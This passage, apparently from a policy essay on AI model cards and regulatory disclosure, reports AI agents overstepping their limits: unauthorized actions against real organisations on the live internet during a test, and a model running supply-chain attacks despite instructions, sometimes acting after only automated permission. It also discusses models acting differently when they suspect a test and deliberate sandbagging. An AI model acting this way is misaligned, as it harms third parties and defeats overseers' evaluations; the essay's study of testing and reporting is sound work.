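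AISI had its own incident during the summer. In ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its cyber classifiers disabled. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. After AISI and the security company Irregular reported incidents involving OpenAI's models, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing, CyberScoop reports.

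Investigators need more access after an incident than most testers get before a release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar events. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. That would help distinguish a general tendency from an accident of one badly designed evaluation.

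### AISI's September findings on GPT-6 Astra

AISI based its simulated hacking exercises for Astra on recent cases in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that other people use. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after Astra's release, AISI reported that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

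AISI had tested Astra for this capability before release, and OpenAI had reported the misbehaviour in the original card. OpenAI had also disclosed that Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply. In the card, 60 of 499 samples were bad (12%), well below the later 29.2%. AISI may have changed the scenarios in between or counted different actions.

The most important new information was the comparison with Sol. OpenAI's summary describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, and most of OpenAI's own tests support that. But on AISI's test, Astra completed these attacks more than four times as often as Sol, and the card's account of AISI's work gave no figures for older models. A company choosing between the two would have wanted to know this, even though the difference is partly one of skill, since Sol might attempt such an attack and fail.

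AISI acknowledges that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation, but considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside one. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that should block such attacks in the released product. These caveats make the real-world rate very uncertain, but they apply to the card's figures as well, so they don't justify omitting the comparison.

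AISI also points out that tests modelled on past incidents can't cover failures that no earlier model has shown. AISI says finding those failures is still an open problem. Open-ended testing and invented tasks are meant to address it.

### A test that AISI expected to last longer

AISI staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt, a result AISI published on 1 December.

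Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If conditions stay the same, 11 successes out of 11 mean that GPT-6 Astra's success rate is at least 76% with 95% confidence, by the formula behind the rule of three.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no human defenders were watching the network. It also reports that a misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, so the result shows much more about what the models could do inside a network than about whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points, inside and outside the network,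 separately in the next version.

Zero Energy was usefully open-ended because AISI gave the models a goal and let them choose the method. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI treats the results as a lower bound and thinks the models can probably do more.

OpenAI's September card had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular's results in the card were consistent with that rating. The capability was already known, and the mistaken forecast was AISI's, not OpenAI's. The December test added evidence of how reliably Astra could use this capability on an unfamiliar network.

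OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public version came with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards are relevant to how easily a customer could misuse the model, but the reply doesn't dispute what the underlying model can do.

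### When a finding should lead to a revised report

The developer should revise the report if a finding would change what a reader concludes from it. The clearest case is a success on a capability that the report marks as untested or scores as low. Once somebody has confirmed the success, the developer should add it with the model version, the conditions and the date. The developer should also revise the report if a finding reverses a comparison, and should put the new result in the summary, since many people read only the summary.

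By this standard, AISI's comparison of Astra with Sol deserved a change to the card. The Zero Energy result needed only a dated note with a link, because it strengthened a conclusion that OpenAI had already published. A striking anecdote from a user should wait until somebody has reproduced it, although the developer can say in the meantime that it is investigating. (The EU has its own rules on when a developer must update its report.)

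OpenAI revises its cards. The change log for Astra has six entries between 9 and 29 September 2026. In one, OpenAI clarified how the honeypot test relates to the Hugging Face incident and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Others cover corrected health scores, updated alignment tests and new products. None mentions AISI's figures of 28 September, but the last entry came only a day later.

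New results about an old model can also appear in its successor's card. OpenAI published Sol's 55.4% on the honeypot test in the Astra card, where someone still using Sol might never look. Adding a link to the new result in the older card would solve this and take almost no effort. Until developers do that routinely, anyone relying on an older model should check the cards of its successors.

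## What laws and codes require a report to state

Adding new findings to an old model card is mostly voluntary, but some disclosures are compulsory. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require certain AI developers to document their models, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European and Californian rules contain no general requirement to list untested capabilities, but they do require developers to explain some related gaps, such as the lack of an outside evaluator.

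The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code that helps companies comply with it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. The AI Act still applies to models they place on the European market, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

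| Document | Who must write it | Who reads it | What it must cover about capabilities | Must it list what nobody tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report (EU Code) | Signatories with the most advanced models | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | Relevant test results, methods, elicitation and samples | No |
| Technical documentation (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for open-source ones | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | The testing process and evaluation results | No |
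| Information for downstream providers (AI Act) | The same | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Enough for a good understanding of capabilities and limitations | Not expressly |
| Training-data summary (AI Act) | All providers of general-purpose models | The public | Nothing | No |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | Developers of models above a computation threshold | The public | Intended uses; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | No |

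### The Model Report and its readers

The most detailed duties are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which requires signatories to prepare a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought in July 2025 that the chapter might shape what governments elsewhere expect of developers.

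The chapter covers only models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to this group. (The small models in *Deep Ignorance* took about one three-hundredth of that.) In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting say they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They worry that hundreds of models may soon exceed the threshold.

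The main reader is the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. Signatories give it the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

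The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A system card is a different document from the Model Report, so the AI Office may have a test result for a capability that the card doesn't mention.

The Code requires every signatory to analyse four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must analyse harmful manipulation even though it no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework. This doesn't necessarily require the persuasion test that Astra is missing, because the Code lets signatories evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (Samwald et al.). OpenAI could measure how often Astra tries to manipulate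 people without measuring how well it does so.

### Results, settings and five samples

Measure 7.3 requires signatories to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. They must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and explain how scores compare with human scores and across model versions and test settings. They must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited, much as Bowen and colleagues recommended. If developers published all this, readers would have many of the settings that Reuel and colleagues found missing from public results.

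The word "relevant" gives signatories some discretion. A signatory could leave out the result of a test it considered irrelevant, and a test that nobody ran has no result to include. The AI Office may notice that a test was never run from other parts of the Model Report, since the signatory must also describe how it identified the risks and what it assumed about the model's use. But the Office would have to compare those parts itself, because nothing requires the signatory to list the tests it did not run in one place.

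Signatories must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any important run that affected the developer's view of a risk. The samples show a regulator what a test consisted of and will probably reveal a common defect. For example, if half of a model's answers failed because of their format, five random samples would include at least one such answer 97% of the time.

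Five samples are nearly useless for finding rare problems. If a model cheats in 5% of runs, the probability that at least one of the five shows it is

$$1-(1-0.05)^5\approx 0.23$$

If a behaviour appears in none of five samples, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 45%, by the exact formula that the rule of three approximates. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should for any test that a safety argument depends on.

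The Code is stricter about missing outside tests. A signatory must have independent evaluators test the model unless the model qualifies as similar to a safe one (explained below) or the company can't find suitable evaluators. The company can use the second exception only if it searched early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then explain the missing tests in the Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model. A similar rule for untested capabilities would be easy to write.

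### Testing for surprises

Measure 3.2, the Code's most direct response to capabilities that nobody listed, requires open-ended testing meant to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". A signatory that ran only a fixed set of benchmarks would not meet this requirement.

But the measure sets no minimum number of hours, testers or methods, so a company could assign ten experts for a month or two employees for a few days. The AI Office could object to the second under the general requirement that evaluations be "at least state-of-the-art", though there is little agreement on what counts as state of the art in open-ended testing. The duty also concerns systemic risks, so testers who found that a model could control a robot might have to report it if the skill made a serious accident more likely, but not simply because it surprised them.

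The rules on elicitation are more specific. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise the risk that a test understates the model's capabilities, including through sandbagging. It lists methods such as adapting computation, tools and harnesses, improving prompts, and fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve and the conditions in which customers are expected to use the model. The requirement to match attackers is close to the main premise of the inability argument by Goemans and colleagues, and is similarly hard to satisfy when the attacker is a state.

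Samwald and colleagues also want companies to fund checks of results for software bugs and refusals that lower a score. Such checks would have helped with several of the tests described earlier, in which the model failed because of the test's set-up.

### A margin for poor elicitation

Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin because even good testers miss things. Signatories define levels of risk by measurable capabilities and allow for uncertainty when they decide whether a model is acceptable. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and improvements in the model after testing.

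Suppose a developer decides that danger begins at 60% on a cybersecurity test, and its new model scores 48%. Better harnesses have raised the scores of its earlier models by about 15 points after release. The new model could plausibly reach 63%, so a gap of 12 points is too small. (The figures are invented, but a company with a few years of records could do this calculation with its own.)

The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, which is reasonable given how much the elicitation gap varies from test to test. But this lets a developer choose a margin its model happens to satisfy, so the reasons for the margin matter more than its size. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include the details of the margin.

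### Conditions under which the argument fails

Signatories must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Of all the Code's requirements, the second comes closest to requiring a statement of what the tests did not establish. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe based on tests that allowed ten attempts at each task and on customers being unable to fine-tune it. The developer would need to reconsider that argument if it launched a product that made 1,000 attempts or opened the model to fine-tuning.

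Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the Model Report when a change materially undermines the case for release. The change may be one of these conditions coming true, the model gaining new tools or more computation, a serious incident involving a similar model, or a better test suggesting that the first assessment was materially inaccurate. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

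Every condition a developer writes down could later oblige it to do more work, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to list only a few, vague conditions. The AI Office could discourage this by asking why a developer left out an obvious condition, such as a better harness.

The update rules would have covered a case like GPT-5.4 Pro. The Model Report has to describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ, and more computation is one of the listed grounds for updating it. If Pro's parallel attempts made it materially more dangerous than Thinking, OpenAI would have had to address that in its Model Report, even without publishing a card. Otherwise, describing the two versions might have been enough.

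It is harder to say whether AISI's September comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol would require an update. It could if OpenAI had argued to the AI Office that Astra was acceptable partly because it misbehaved less than Sol, since the new figures would weaken that argument. The figures might matter very little if OpenAI had instead relied on safeguards that block such attacks.

Companies must also provide an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and propensities haven't changed. Discovering a capability after release probably still requires an update, even if it doesn't count as a change in the model, because the other grounds for an update include signs that the original assessment was wrong.

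### When similarity replaces some of the work

Appendix 2.2 allows a company to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The classification applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. It requires all of the following:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
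- No known difference between the models could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think that it has increased.

The earlier model must qualify as a safe reference model, which usually means that it went through the full assessment and the AI Office received its Model Report. A model released before the chapter was published in July 2025 can qualify without those steps if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

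A company that meets these conditions can skip independent outside evaluation for the risk in question. It also doesn't have to offer outside evaluators free access after release, and it may not have to publish a summary. It must still give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the classification. If the earlier model turns out not to be a safe reference, the company has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

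There is a good argument for not repeating every test when a developer releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested thoroughly, because repeating them would take time from testers who could be examining something new. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that models' scores are quite predictable from one another, particularly when a close peer already has results.

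The inference depends on choosing benchmarks that measure the risk. If the strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* had been the reference, the unfiltered model would have looked almost identical on general benchmarks, but the biology test would have shown a clear difference.

Lightweight benchmarks are also imprecise. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

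$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.6\times 0.4}{100}}\approx 0.07$$

With 100 questions, the 95% range for the true difference is about 14 points in either direction, and with 1,000 it is about four. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the range. The appendix requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors, so a company that relied on 100 questions would have to explain why that was enough.

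The condition about known differences is the weakest, because a developer that doesn't look for a difference won't know of one. The appendix lists architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety measures as examples of differences to consider. Training data isn't among them, although the list is open-ended and Measure 7.1 separately requires a description of how the training differs from that of other models. A developer that trained the new model on thousands of additional hacking exercises should not be able to claim it knew of no relevant difference merely because a short benchmark didn't show one.

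Small increases could also add up. Each model could serve as the reference for the next once the company had completed the required assessment, and the appendix doesn't expressly require a comparison with the original reference. If five successive models each scored two points higher than the one before, the last would be ten points above the original. This is my interpretation, and the AI Office could consider a ten-point increase material even if it happened gradually.

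The route is sensible for a small revision with unchanged training. It is much less convincing for a new generation of models, because the comparison can't reveal differences that the benchmarks don't measure and the company doesn't already know about.

### The AI Act's rules for ordinary models

Most general-purpose models fall outside the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out what their providers must do. Providers must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model information that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of it. They must also publish a summary of the training content.

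Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the first two documents unless the model has systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary. For a small open model, the summary may be the only one of these documents that a user can count on finding, and it contains no test results.

Annexes to the Act list the minimum contents. For companies that build on a model, the list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the model's intended tasks, size, licence and input formats, and information about its training data. It has no item for capabilities or test results, so a provider could complete it without giving a customer a good understanding of what the model can do. Since Article 53 requires both that understanding and the listed items, the more natural reading is that completing the list isn't always enough.

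For models with systemic risk, the documentation for authorities under Annex XI must include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and their results, including the method used to identify the model's limitations. This still describes what the developer did, though a regulator could reasonably ask for the method's limitations too.

The Code's Transparency chapter includes a standard form for ordinary documentation, the *Model Documentation Form*. It has fields for the model's architecture, the energy used to train it (to two significant figures) and the maximum size of its inputs. No field covers capabilities, evaluation results or what nobody tested, so a company could complete the form for a model that no one had evaluated. The closest field is "Intended uses", which has a recommended length of 200 words and lets a provider describe prohibited uses instead.

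Under the form, authorities get the most useful training information, a general description of the fields and languages the data cover, but companies that build on the model do not. Those companies get a general description of how the provider cleaned and filtered the data, which may include whether it removed a subject.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories must provide additional information on request if a company building on the model needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product. They have 14 days to do so except in exceptional circumstances, and they may protect trade secrets. A bank planning a Hungarian customer service agent could therefore ask how many of the safety tests were in Hungarian. "None" would be an acceptable answer, and the bank would then know that it had to run its own tests in Hungarian.

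### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model of this kind. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions, but it need not include test results.

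Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it concerns a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A large developer therefore has no duty under this law to report a modest skill at persuasion, even if it tested for one. The developer may put all the required information in a system card.

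SB 53 also lets a developer redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, the developer must include a note describing what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. A reader of that note can tell that a result exists. But large developers need to publish only summaries, and a result left out of a summary may not count as redacted, in which case there would be no note.

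New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act targets large developers of the strongest models, relies on published safety frameworks, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise those developers. A report that satisfies California's law may not satisfy New York's or Illinois's SB 315, because small differences in wording can determine whether a company may lawfully leave a test unmentioned.

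### Whether silence can mislead

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't expressly say whether omitting an untested capability could count as one. Any answer is an interpretation of the text, and a court might disagree with it.

Suppose a large developer tests whether its model can help people build biological weapons but runs no tests on nuclear weapons. If the report describes the biology tests and never mentions nuclear weapons, it probably doesn't breach the prohibition, because the developer has made no statement about them. If the report states that "our testing found no catastrophic weapons risk", the sentence might be literally true but still mislead, because a reader would naturally assume that the tests covered nuclear weapons too.

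American securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure omissions do not breach one rule against misleading investors, but half-truths can. The case is only an analogy because it concerned a different law.

SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer might rely on that exception if it had strong evidence that its model could provide no more information about nuclear weapons than an earlier, well-tested one. The exception would be harder to use if employees had warned that the missing test was important. A capability that nobody could have anticipated is unlikely to make an earlier statement misleading, but repeating the statement after the capability is discovered might be misleading.

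The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from knowingly making materially misleading statements or "omissions." That wording would give prosecutors a better argument against a report that skipped an important test without saying so, but they would still have to show that the developer knew what it was leaving out.

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request. Because the Act covers incomplete information, omissions are riskier than under California's law, but only in responses to such requests. A regulator who wants to know about untested capabilities should therefore ask which tests the company didn't run. In both the EU and California, a developer can avoid most of the risk by adding a sentence such as "We did not test for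 help with nuclear weapons."

### Enforcement

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them started a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the date as 2 August 2026 and lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the possible actions. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so signing it doesn't make a company immune from enforcement.

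Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three models the chapter's chairs gave as examples of what it was meant to cover. The later deadline does not apply to GPT-6 Astra.

Outsiders can do little to check the quality of a Model Report, so a lot depends on the AI Office's ability to read it critically. In 2025 the chairs recommended that the office's AI safety unit grow to 100 people. They also recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years and having a separate team follow new developments in AI, because the existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines.

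Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but a public finding that it had misled people about catastrophic risk could cost it far more in lost customers.

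## Writing down what was not tested

Few laws require developers to list what they did not test, so a report's writers mostly decide whether to include such a list and what form it takes. Researchers have published several templates for evaluation reports. These work well for describing the tests that were run, but a writer who wants to disclose the tests that were not run has to add to the template.

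### What three templates ask for

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up 28 criteria and revised them after consulting 23 experts. For each test in a report, a grader gives half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the stricter version. Only about 20 criteria apply to a typical test because some are alternatives, such as describing the people who graded the answers or describing the model that did so.

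The criteria on limits require authors to state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would rule out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more would only mean that further tests were needed, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work.

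Authors must also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether the team had any notable disagreements, and how they expect the model's performance to improve over the next three to six months. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the forecast has to cover 12 to 24 months.

Some STREAM criteria give developers credit for admitting a test's limits. For example, a developer that ran a test under only one set of conditions can get full marks by saying so and explaining why. But STREAM has no criterion for tests that nobody ran, so a developer could describe a single biology test perfectly, publish nothing on chemistry, and lose no points.

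*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who the testers were, who paid them and what access they had. The checklist partly serves as a list of gaps, because testers using it state which aspects of the system they excluded, whether they had the resources to run everything they had planned, and what changes would make the evaluation obsolete.

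The question about resources is particularly useful because it covers planned tests, which testers evidently thought were worth running. SecureBio, which had to reduce its assessment of GPT-6 Astra for lack of time, could have answered it by naming the tests it dropped. The question about exclusions is weaker because it covers only what testers deliberately left out, and they could answer it by naming software components without mentioning any capability.

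EvalCards, the short template by Dhar and colleagues, has fields for the languages tested and for the kinds of input and output, such as text or images. The language field can reveal a common gap between the languages a model was trained on and those it was tested on. Qwen3's developer announced that the model's training covered 119 languages, but Dhar and colleagues could list only 63 from the benchmarks behind the published scores. They therefore found no published test for at least 56 of the training languages.

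The template has no row for an untested capability, and "N.A" can mean either that a test was not run or that its results were not published. For example, every safety field in the card for Gemini Flash 2.0 is "N.A", although Google had announced that an internal committee reviewed the model's risks.

### How published reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The developers published their reports before STREAM existed, so they couldn't have followed it.

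OpenAI's report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the reports and found that 16 of 23 criteria had been met at least partly. No report met the other seven, which included a full description of the elicitation and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A reader needs both to judge whether a low score shows the model's limit.

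One omission hid an improvement between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later required models to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have been close to the highest it allowed. Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

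Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that it outperformed experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (For the virology test, the human score came from the harder format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

These grades involve judgement, although the researchers discussed their disagreements and invited the companies to comment. The grades cover reports from spring 2025, and some newer cards, such as OpenAI's for Astra, do state thresholds.

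Staufer and colleagues surveyed 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outside testers. They rated nine items from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on describing what the testers evaluated (1.25) but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Limitations had the highest average, 1.30, but ten of the 18 reports that discussed them did so only minimally.

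None of the 20 documents stated what would make its results obsolete, a serious omission when a better harness can multiply a model's score within months. The survey used a coarse scale and measured how thoroughly authors reported their tests, not how good the tests were. Four documents from Google DeepMind scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so what a company is able to disclose can't fully explain the difference.

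### Four labels

A reader of any of these templates still has to work out what kind of evidence supports each capability claim. I suggest giving every such claim one of four labels: shown, bounded, inferred or not tested. I devised these labels from the evidence in the earlier sections, and no existing standard uses them.

*Shown* means that the model has succeeded at least once under conditions the authors describe. Someone should have read the transcript to rule out cheating, memorized answers and grading errors. The label gives a lower bound on what the model can do, so the authors should add how often the model succeeded and whether more attempts or better tools were still raising its score.

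*Bounded* means that the model failed, or scored below some level, and the authors claim a limit for a particular kind of user under stated conditions. This label needs the most evidence. The testers must have elicited the capability at least as well as that user could, and made enough attempts to calculate a limit. They should also have set the threshold beforehand and checked for sandbagging.

A weak test can still support an upper bound on a model's success rate, but only for the conditions tested. If testers tried a task ten times with a default prompt and never succeeded, they can say with 95% confidence that the success rate with that prompt is at most 26%. Stating this bound in the report makes it clear how little the test established.

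No check for sandbagging is perfect. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that if a model can deliberately underperform, every statement about its capabilities has an error that nobody can measure. The safety case it discusses therefore uses controls that don't depend on capability measurements. For example, detection examines the code an agent actually produces, however capable the agent is. Developers should also have such controls if a wrong bound on a model's capabilities could lead to severe harm.

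*Inferred* means that nobody tested the capability directly, but the authors can estimate it from other evidence, such as scores on related benchmarks, similarity to a tested model or a well-documented filter on the training data. They should give the estimate with a range, name the evidence and explain the most likely way it could mislead them.

*Not tested* means that, as far as the authors know, nobody ran a relevant test, and that they have no estimate worth publishing. The authors don't need evidence about the model to use this label, but they need to have asked their own teams and the outside testers. They should also give a reason, such as a lack of time or equipment, or a judgement that the risk was low.

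A developer that keeps a result confidential should still use the label that fits the result and say that it has withheld the details. Calling the capability "not tested" would be false. One capability may need two rows, for example one for novices and one for experts working for a state.

### A filled-in example

The model below, Larkspur 2, is invented, and so are its results.

| | Shown | Bounded | Inferred | Not tested |
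|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | Breaking into a defended company network without human help | Answering questions about documents in Hungarian | Controlling physical machines |
| Version | 2.0, helpful-only | 2.0, helpful-only, fine-tuned on 500 solved exercises | 2.0, as released | None |
| Elicitation | Browser, terminal and debugger; up to 100 steps | Best of four harnesses; up to 500 steps, by which point partial scores had stopped rising | None; estimate from 12 other scores and from 45 models with results on a Hungarian benchmark | None |
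| Attempts | 10 on each of 40 flaws | 1 on each of 300 simulated networks | 0 | 0 |
| Result | 26 flaws exploited at least once | No successes | Predicted score of 71% | None |
| Uncertainty | 50% to 78% of similar flaws (95% range); better tools might raise this | Success rate of at most 1% per attempt on similar networks (95% confidence), for customers without access to the weights | 57% to 85% (90% range) | No estimate; the company had no suitable equipment |
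| Test again if | The model gets new tools or a larger step limit | An outsider reports a break-in, a better harness appears, or six months pass | A customer plans to use the model in Hungarian | Anyone plans to connect the model to a robot or industrial equipment |

The bound in the second column is weaker than it looks, because an attacker with a 1% success rate would still have almost a 40% chance of getting in at least once in 50 independent attempts. To bring that chance below 5%, the developer would have to rule out success rates above about 0.1%, which takes roughly 3,000 test attempts without a success. The developer could run those tests, or keep the current bound and state that it doesn't cover persistent attackers.

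Developers are most likely to skip the last row of the table. Without it, a customer might connect Larkspur 2 to a factory robot a year later and assume that somebody had tested it for that use.

Many authors would be tempted to summarise the table in one sentence:

> No concerning capabilities were found.

That sentence doesn't tell the reader who looked, where they looked or what they would have found concerning. It would also be true if nobody had run any tests. A better summary would be:

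> Larkspur 2 exploited 26 of 40 known flaws in web applications. It did not break into any of 300 simulated company networks, so its success rate on similar networks should be at most about 1% per attempt for customers without access to the weights. We estimated its ability in Hungarian from other scores. We did not test whether it can control physical machines.

The rewrite is longer, but it would still fit at the top of a model card.

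A general disclaimer is only slightly better than none. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes chemical and biological tests of knowledge and experimental design, and warns that they are "not comprehensive across all capabilities that could be enabling in real-world use". That is honest, and naming the two areas helps, but a reader can't tell which capabilities were not tested. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has a more useful list of five "scope exclusions", including multimodal output and long tasks that an agent carries out on its own. A developer could add a similar list to a model card with very little work.

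### Objections to listing the gaps

Listing gaps in safeguard testing might help attackers, because a sentence such as "We did not test our filters on requests in Hungarian" gives them an obvious thing to try. This concern is a weaker reason not to list untested capabilities, because an attacker who reads that nobody tested a skill still doesn't know whether the model has it, and could have tried it anyway.

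The developer can move sensitive entries to a confidential annex for a regulator or a government institute. Similarly, authors lose no points under STREAM for omitting sensitive details if they confirm in the report that an independent party has received them and if that party provides a statement about them. The public version should still give the number of entries withheld and their general subject.

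But an annex doesn't help the customer who needed the information. A developer could also use it to hide gaps that are merely embarrassing, so the outside party should be able to insist that the developer publish an entry. This works only if the outside party is willing to annoy the developer, and some testers depend on developers for access to the next model.

Another objection is that nobody could list everything a general-purpose model might be able to do. A fixed reference list solves the practical part of this problem. The fourteen capabilities in the EU Code are one candidate. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, lists 40 capabilities in 12 areas, drawn largely from documented agent failures. If every developer used the same list, none could leave out an awkward row, and customers could compare models row by row.

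Recording what was not tested would add little work. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time that testers are already short of, especially in small organisations. But when McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and a "not tested" row needs only one or two.

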